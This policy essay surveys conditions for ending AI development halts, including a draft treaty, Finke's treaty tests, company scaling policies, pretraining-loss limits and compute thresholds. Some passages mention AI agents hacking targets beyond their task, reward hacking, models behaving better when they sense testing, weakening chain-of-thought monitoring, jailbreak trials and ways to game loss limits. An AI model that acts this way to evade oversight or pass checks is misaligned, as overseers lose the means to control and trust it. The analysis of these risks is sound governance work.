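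*What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) argues that citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding how much risk a society should bear and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. It argues that they are poorly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. On this view, an assembly could help with the statement's second condition but not its first. For example, it could decide that a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is acceptable, but not determine whether a given system meets that standard.

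Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* questions why people who want democratic AI focus so much on deliberation and lotteries, and proposes a view of politics based on "contentious publics". Organised groups can keep up pressure after a decision, while an assembly usually disbands. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate unfiltered, but after it reported in 2020, he rejected some and parliament weakened others.

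Austin wants any AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. An assembly does well on representation, but voters cannot remove its members. A worldwide lottery would also need the cooperation of governments that don't hold free elections. If Beijing chose the Chinese members, or watched how they voted, the United States would have no more reason to trust the assembly than to trust Beijing.

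### Lifting conditions in other calls

Campaigners for other halts have chosen different end points.

| Call | What stops | When it may resume | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | The laboratories, or governments |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
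| Metzinger's moratorium | Research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it | 2050 | Nobody needs to |
| Sanders's data centre bill, March 2026 | AI data centres | Once strong national safeguards are in place | Not specified in the announcement |
| Sanders and Casar's pause, September 2026 | Advanced AI development | Once a new federal agency has set rules | Congress and the agency |
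| Sanders and Casar's ban, September 2026 | Superintelligence | Never | Nobody |

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger worries that machines themselves could suffer. If an AI system could have conscious experiences, a developer might create one that suffers and then copy it millions of times. Scientists have no accepted theory of consciousness, so Metzinger regards the risk as impossible to calculate and wants a global ban until 2050 on research that might lead to conscious AI. Because the end date is fixed, no one would have to argue about whether the world has agreed. But 2050 could arrive before anyone understands consciousness, and the ban would then end with the risk still impossible to calculate. Metzinger doubts that governments will adopt his proposal in time.

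Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has moved from a list of conditions to an institutional condition. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes a halt that would last until safeguards ensured that AI was safe and effective, that workers shared its economic gains, and that it did not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. Under these terms, even a perfectly controllable AI system could remain on hold because it raised electricity prices. Ball had predicted this mixture of safety and economic conditions.

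In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill with a narrower condition. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Anyone could tell whether the agency existed and had published its rules. But an administration could end the pause by setting lenient rules, or Congress could prolong it by withholding the agency's funding.

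The same bill would ban superintelligence permanently and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Taken literally, the ban is stricter than the 2025 statement, but a later Congress could repeal it without a scientific consensus.

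## Draft treaties and how they would end

Sanders and Casar's proposed ban would bind only developers under American law, so laboratories in China could continue. On 20 September 2026, Sanders (2026) urged President Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. AI was then at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Two days after Sanders's appeal, however, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

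Researchers have drafted such treaties anyway. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a worldwide ban on AI systems that need more than an agreed amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, and the researchers offer their draft as one way to carry out the prohibition that the 2025 statement called for.

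### Exact limits on training and chips

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it takes. It measures groups of chips against the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

| What the draft limits | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
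| Chips in one place or network | 16 H100s or the equivalent, about $500,000 in 2025 | Must be in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small cluster could therefore train modest models without asking permission, but would need a long time to break the ban.

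Companies already train well above the strict limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) estimates that about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. Companies could keep running these models but could not train successors on the same scale. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, so the draft also restricts research into training methods and AI chips.

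Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains beyond the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Dean Ball had objected to the 2025 statement on the grounds that any workable definition would also cover systems people want. Scher and colleagues accept much of that drawback, though the treaty's technical body could exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

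### Who could change the limits

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and its first members would be the United States and China. Below it, a technical body under a Director-General would track chips, monitor training and propose new thresholds. Either government could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council would act only by consensus.

The Director-General could act alone to change a threshold when waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could attend a review conference every three years and suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore. Even a permitted training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.

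Scher and colleagues count the consensus requirement as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It also makes the limits harder to tighten. Suppose a researcher discovers how to reach a dangerous level of capability with only 10²³ operations. The Director-General could lower the strict limit the same day, but the old limit would return a month later if either government withheld its approval.

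### The missing end

The draft is much less exact about when the halt should end. In the paper that accompanies the articles, Scher and colleagues list conditions that "may" apply:

- a strong research field in alignment, meaning methods for making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, with a record of success over several years
- "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence
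- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a single AI project under global monitoring

They add that world leaders may also want to deal with unemployment, concentration of power and international instability first.

None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. The draft specifies how much data may pass between two racks of chips before they count as one cluster, but not which experts must agree on alignment or who would announce their agreement. In their notes on the training limits, the drafters explain that treaties often use numbers to prevent disputes over the meaning of words. That reason applies equally to the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

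As drafted, the treaty has unlimited duration, and only the Council can end the halt. Legally, that decision depends on agreement between the United States and China. They could lift the limits while most alignment researchers objected, or keep them after every researcher was satisfied. Two governments can agree more easily than the whole world can, but the articles don't require them to base their decision on the evidence about safety.

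A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but withdrawing would not be a practical way to resume development. Before leaving, the country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If credible evidence later showed that it was trying to build superintelligence, the remaining members could sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort.

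Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt could last decades. They think alignment is probably a hard problem, and that a shorter pause of perhaps five years might reduce the risk substantially but not enough. They don't want the halt to be permanent, since the last stage of their plan is the safe introduction of superintelligence. They could also fairly answer that nobody can write precise criteria for ending the halt until the problem is better understood. But a government deciding whether to sign would want to know what those criteria were, and "consensus" gives it little to plan around.

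### How other treaties end

Finke takes up this problem in the July 2026 paper that distinguishes relaxing a restriction from ending it. The paper assumes a cap on training compute like the one in the MIRI draft. The signatories would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions. Finke first looks at nine arms-control and environmental treaties for precedents.

| Treaty | Duration | What happened |
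|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a decision on extension | Extended indefinitely in 1995; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | No member has withdrawn |
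| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | No end date | No member has withdrawn |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | No end date | No member has withdrawn |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), 1991 | 15 years, with possible extensions | Expired; its successor, New START, has expired too |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | The United States has withdrawn twice |
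| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | No nuclear-armed state has joined |

None of the nine drafts sets criteria for ending the treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly regulate withdrawal by individual members before that purpose is met. Five allow a country to withdraw when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause.

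The absence of such criteria is understandable. Governments that agreed to protect the ozone layer did not plan to resume destroying it once conditions improved, and few people hope that germ warfare can someday be resumed safely. By contrast, an AI treaty of the kind Finke has in mind would restrict something that its members expect to want later. Its drafters can therefore learn a lot from these precedents about withdrawal clauses, but almost nothing about conditions for lifting the restrictions.

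### Four tests and their order

Finke proposes four tests for a lifting condition.

**Accuracy** means that the condition tracks the actual risk. Drafters have to guard against both companies that exploit its wording and supporters of the ban who try to make a safe technology look dangerous.

A condition is **verifiable** if everyone can tell when it has been met, which requires a clear definition and evidence that all the signatories trust.

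**Preservation of sovereignty** means that a country keeps a plausible way to leave the treaty if its view of the risks and benefits changes. Without one, a government that changes its mind is more likely to break the treaty.

**Precedent** means that a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty, which gives governments more confidence in it.

Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. The ranking depends on how worried the signatories are. Finke assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when that fear persuaded countries to accept international inspectors in their nuclear plants. Finke's signatories also expect large economic gains from AI, so they care about recognising when it becomes safe to continue. A government that feared AI less, as the present American government seems to, would presumably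 put sovereignty first.

### How the options score

These are Finke's grades. A high grade for sovereignty means that a condition leaves countries more freedom.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lifting condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
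| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are rough judgments, and Finke's own discussion rates the precedent for having no condition as low, where the table has medium.

A treaty that sets no condition for lifting its ban would suit people who think nobody should ever build certain kinds of AI, but it would not necessarily last forever. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to any treaty can end it at any time if all of them consent. Omitting the condition therefore makes unanimous consensus among the parties the default condition for lifting the ban.

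A fixed time limit is easy to check and has been used often, but its expiry wouldn't show whether AI had become safer. Companies that expected the ban to lapse could spend the waiting period preparing to restart quickly. Lobbyists could also time their campaigns around the expiry date.

A withdrawal clause lets one country leave without ending the treaty for the rest. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty buys enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so signatories with a longer notice period might still be waiting to leave when that country began training. Only 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. The MIRI draft sets the period at twelve months because of the opposite risk,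 that the departing country will build superintelligence.

#### Expert consensus and technical milestones

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. Finke grades expert consensus and technical milestones together under this heading, although they probably deserve different grades. A council of experts could respond to dangers the drafters had not foreseen, while milestones would be easier to check.

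Finke also suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China on what would make further development safe, but expects that today they would give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority. Their views may converge as the risks become more apparent. If the experts do disagree this much, a treaty that depended on their consensus would start with its condition unmet, because they would lack evidence and also disagree about what evidence they need.

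The most demanding milestone is a mathematical proof. Researchers would extract the algorithm a trained model has learned, state the safety requirements formally and prove that the algorithm meets them. A computer could check the proof, but many developers regard the approach as intractable.

Another possible milestone is resistance to attack. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None got such answers on all ten test questions, though many succeeded on some. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. A treaty that required only that no tester succeed on all ten would have lifted the restriction after the first trial, even though the system failed that same requirement in the second.

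A third milestone would require researchers to identify every concept a model uses and to explain its outputs in terms of those concepts. Nobody has yet turned this aim into a test that a treaty could use.

For social preparedness, each government could submit a report on how it would handle problems such as sudden job losses. The reports would be easy to count, but a government could file one without being prepared, or fail to file one at all. By September 2025, only 57 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had submitted the climate plans due that February.

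#### Incidents, a joint project and a later decision

Governments could relax the cap after a period without serious AI accidents or misuse. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. With this rule, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose. Governments would also learn little from a quiet period under the cap about the more powerful systems that developers would build without it.

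A single global AI project would remove the race between companies and could spend more on safety. But it would need extraordinary cooperation and might become more powerful than some of its members. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out. The project would still have to decide when its own work was safe enough to continue.

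The last option is to impose the cap now and let a new organisation work out the conditions for lifting it. Until it does, nobody can assess how accurate those conditions are. The Vienna Convention of 1985 similarly committed countries to research on the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. But the ozone agreements postponed the restrictions themselves, whereas Finke would postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

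### Five years, then a decision

Finke recommends a combination of these options. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for lifting its restrictions. These would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any country could leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

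Suppose a treaty takes effect in 2028, and by 2033 the United States thinks it is safe to continue AI development but China does not. Under the MIRI draft, the cap stays in place because China can veto any change. Under Finke's plan, the disagreement ends the halt, because the treaty expires in 2033 unless the signatories agree to extend it to 2035.

This gives more power to whichever government wants to resume, because it could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the treaty to end. Finke wants the signatories to approve the conditions themselves so that the organisation cannot impose ones that are too lax or too strict. If unanimity seemed unlikely, Finke suggests, a chosen subset of signatories could decide. Excluding the government most eager to resume from that subset would solve the problem in theory, but that government might then refuse to sign.

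Scher and colleagues fear that five years may be too short. If they are right about the difficulty of alignment, the cap would probably expire before the problem is solved. But governments are more likely to sign a treaty with a fixed end date, and a five-year halt would provide more time than a longer one that nobody accepts. Relying on renewal would be a real risk, but the signatories would at least have a working inspection system and five years of evidence when they decided.

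### Scoring "global agreement on acceptable uses"

Finke's tests can also be applied to a treaty that keeps the cap in place until all countries agree on the acceptable uses of AI. The paper doesn't consider this condition, so the grades that follow are not Finke's.

Ethical consensus would be an inaccurate test of when it is safe to raise the cap. Before anyone knew how to control a superintelligence, governments might agree that AI may diagnose cancer but may not run a secret police, and the cap would rise too early. Or researchers might solve the control problem while governments still argued about surveillance, and the cap would stay in place for reasons unrelated to control. The condition is relevant to misuse, but a list of forbidden uses does not stop anyone who ignores it.

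As worded, the condition rates low on verifiability. UNESCO's members adopted a text in 2021 that rejects mass surveillance and social scoring, and a company could argue that this met the condition. Drafters could raise the rating to high by requiring a stated number of countries to ratify a specific list of ethical principles.

The proposal scores low on sovereignty because one country could hold back all the others, and a government that changed its mind about AI could not act on that change. A withdrawal clause would help. The proposal also scores low on precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists permitted purposes, but chemists did not have to wait for that list before doing their work, and the cloning talks broke down over a much shorter list.

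None of the options in Finke's table scores low on all four tests. Better drafting could improve the grades for verifiability and sovereignty, but not the grade for accuracy, which Finke ranks first.

A supporter of the condition could object to the first test because Finke assumes that the treaty exists to reduce danger. The supporter may instead believe that people are entitled to decide together how such a powerful technology will change their lives. On that view, the condition should track consent, and it is highly accurate because global agreement tracks consent better than any safety test. Its main defects are that a single government can withhold consent for everyone else and that that government's citizens may not share its reasons.

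## Measurable limits for frontier AI

Frontier AI companies have proposed measurable conditions instead. A developer would stop or slow down when a measurement crossed a set threshold and resume once a specified safeguard was in place. For example, a company that found its model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus might withhold the model until its filters reliably blocked such requests. The company and its critics could disagree about what AI is for and still accept the same test result. Development would continue by default until a model reached the threshold, whereas the 2025 statement would forbid it from the start.

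### Company policies since 2023

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI later wrote their own. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, describes what these policies have in common. Each company names in advance the capabilities that would create intolerable risk without safeguards, and tests its models for them. Some policies then require particular safeguards, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

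The cheapest tests compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that the company judged safe. If the new model does better, testers can check whether it has a specific skill that amateurs lack, such as laboratory technique. The most expensive tests simulate much of an attack. Novices work through the steps with or without the model's help, and researchers measure how much difference the model makes.

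*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed extending this approach from one company to the whole industry. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop training and deploying it. Other developers would be told of the result and pause work on similar models, and all developers would stop publishing related research. They would resume after investigating the capability, adding precautions and reaching "certain safety thresholds". The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

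The scheme could rely on public pressure, a mutual agreement, a shared auditor or the law. A mutual agreement could break antitrust law, since competitors who jointly hold back products may look like a cartel. A shared auditor who tests every company's models and passes on any warning might reduce that problem. But Alaga and Schuett left open how dangerous a result must be and which models count as similar, so two companies could both support the scheme and disagree about whether a result had triggered it.

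Companies can change the conditions they set for themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause alone, arguing that if careful developers paused, less careful ones would set the pace. After these changes, the two companies mainly commit to testing models, adding safeguards and publishing their reasoning. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but limits give little protection in a race if companies relax them when competitors exceed them.

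### Pacing in place of a pause

In July 2026 staff at AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents hacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, equally out of control, could take over the entire internet.

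He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers now have something to study, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

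1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

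Anthropic committed to the first step, embedded evaluators, without waiting for others. The precedent is banking, where some supervisors work inside the banks they regulate. Without embedded evaluators, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it was keeping to a limit, though the evaluators do not limit anything themselves.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for possible legislation in November. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would stop AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. The fifth principle is pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

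According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the companies' disclosures, Anthropic would also unilaterally delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and work on security and alignment instead. Embedded evaluators could easily check whether six weeks had passed. But the delay, like the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, ends on a schedule whether or not the safety work succeeds. Amodei has also suggested a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for research on AI capabilities.

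### What pretraining loss measures

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit based on a single number, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 50%, 0.11 at 90%, and zero at 100%. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text that the model did not see in training.

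Perplexity is another way to express the same result. It equals *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. When OpenAI tested its models on its own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in 2026, had a loss of 0.761. Assuming natural logarithms, their perplexities were about 2.5 and 2.1.

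Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from this one simple process. Loss is also a practical warning sign because it summarizes broad ability in one number, it does not max out as ordinary tests do, and a company can measure it before the later stages of training.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph of the brief proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and flag signs of misconduct. These monitors become less useful as models learn to solve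 harder problems without writing down their reasoning.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. Starting from 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four at the faster rate, but would need about a year and a half to reach 0.70 at the older rate.

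Both projections are rough, because the faster trend covers less than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it used a small amount of test text. If the faster rate is right, developers who chose 0.70 as their first limit would have until about February 2027 to agree on a milestone.

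### Why equal loss does not mean equal capability

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but named three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. 机器之心 gives the figures Kaplan used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

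| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in capability, although their losses differ by only 0.002. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. If developers had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

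#### Making the number look worse

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could easily evade a loss limit. Companies normally want a low loss, but under this limit a higher loss would make it easier to keep a model legal. A developer could raise the measured loss without weakening the finished product by changing how it adjusts the learning rate near the end of pretraining, or by testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Kaplan thinks such evasion would cost almost nothing, because customers do not pay for low loss. To lower a capability score instead, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors would find a lie more easily.

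Honest companies can also report different losses for equally capable models. Suppose two companies' models each give a particular word a 25% chance of coming next, which is a loss of 1.39 on the whole word. If the first company treats the word as one token, its loss per token is 1.39, but if the second splits it into two, its average is 0.69. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would constrain Anthropic first. OpenAI staff answered that they could easily adjust for this. Davidmanheim still considers loss harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless a company sabotages its result on a known set of test data.

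#### More reinforcement learning

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies to put smaller models through much more reinforcement learning, which is riskier. If a reward is flawed, the model may learn to score highly without doing the task, and more intense training strengthens the habit. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

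Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through this later training in the same group. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, which may explain part of its good score. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary.

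OpenAI worries more about strong pretraining, since models with lower loss can do more tasks without written reasoning. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he replies that monitoring models will improve too, and he considers unlimited reinforcement learning the greater risk. Four models from one company are too few to show which risk is greater.

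He would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch models like o3. It would also require developers to set several limits and decide what to do when a model exceeds only one of them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects to limiting models at all. He argues that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in place, so capabilities could jump as soon as it rose. He would rather cap computing power. He also doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find a way soon. If he is right, developers could measure exactly when to stop but still be unable to show that they had met the milestone for continuing.

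### Compute thresholds in European and American law

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute, which a company can estimate before training starts. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. All three laws impose duties on developers of large models but do not ban training them, whereas the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations.

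In December Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably fewer. These counts include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. If they did, Anthropic is a frontier developer under Californian law, but duties that apply to each frontier model would still not cover many of its models. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover more of them.

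Better algorithms will widen this gap. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 10²⁶ in 2027 and about 3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. The American laws would cover the 2026 model but not the 2028 model, although the two are equally capable. Kaplan thinks a developer working at full speed might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one training run.

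Legislators could lower the threshold, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. A lower threshold would cover more harmless models, though small firms would avoid most of the burden under a revenue test like California's, which reserves the heaviest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year. Treaties face a harder problem because they usually depend on inspectors monitoring large groups of chips, and backslashN fears that smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

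Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments and for generating training data. A cap on all the computing power a company uses to improve capabilities might therefore slow progress even if a cap on single training runs did not. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to specify what such a cap would cover. The definition has to slow progress when regulators enforce it, still work when companies relabel their activities, and be simple enough for experts to apply consistently.

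Counting everything an AI company does would pass all three tests, but it would also restrict safety research. Westover and Sheffield exclude some safety and product work, and would rather count a harmless activity by mistake than miss one that speeds up AI. An inspector could easily add up the operations but would have to judge their purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly pairs production thresholds with a purpose test.

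### What METR could establish at Anthropic

The other measures that Kaplan wants are harder to obtain than loss or compute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, evaluators can tell that it is at least that capable, but they cannot set the upper bound on its abilities that a safety limit needs.

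METR had already tried to measure such abilities from inside a company. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on models, staffing and computing power. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

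Estimates of the pace of AI progress can be very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. If a law required a company to slow down once its rate of progress had doubled, the main estimate would fall just short of the threshold, but a cautious regulator could cite 2.8 and the company could cite 1.5. The law would have to specify which figure counts.

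Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, welcomes the investigation but regrets that the analysis of bottlenecks is missing. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public cannot verify this.

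Access let METR correct the public account. Anthropic had written in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Both versions were technically accurate, but a reader of the public one would have thought Anthropic was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

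METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the October assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic seemed to have also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration." A company can therefore set a threshold in advance and still dispute, in good faith, whether it has crossed it.

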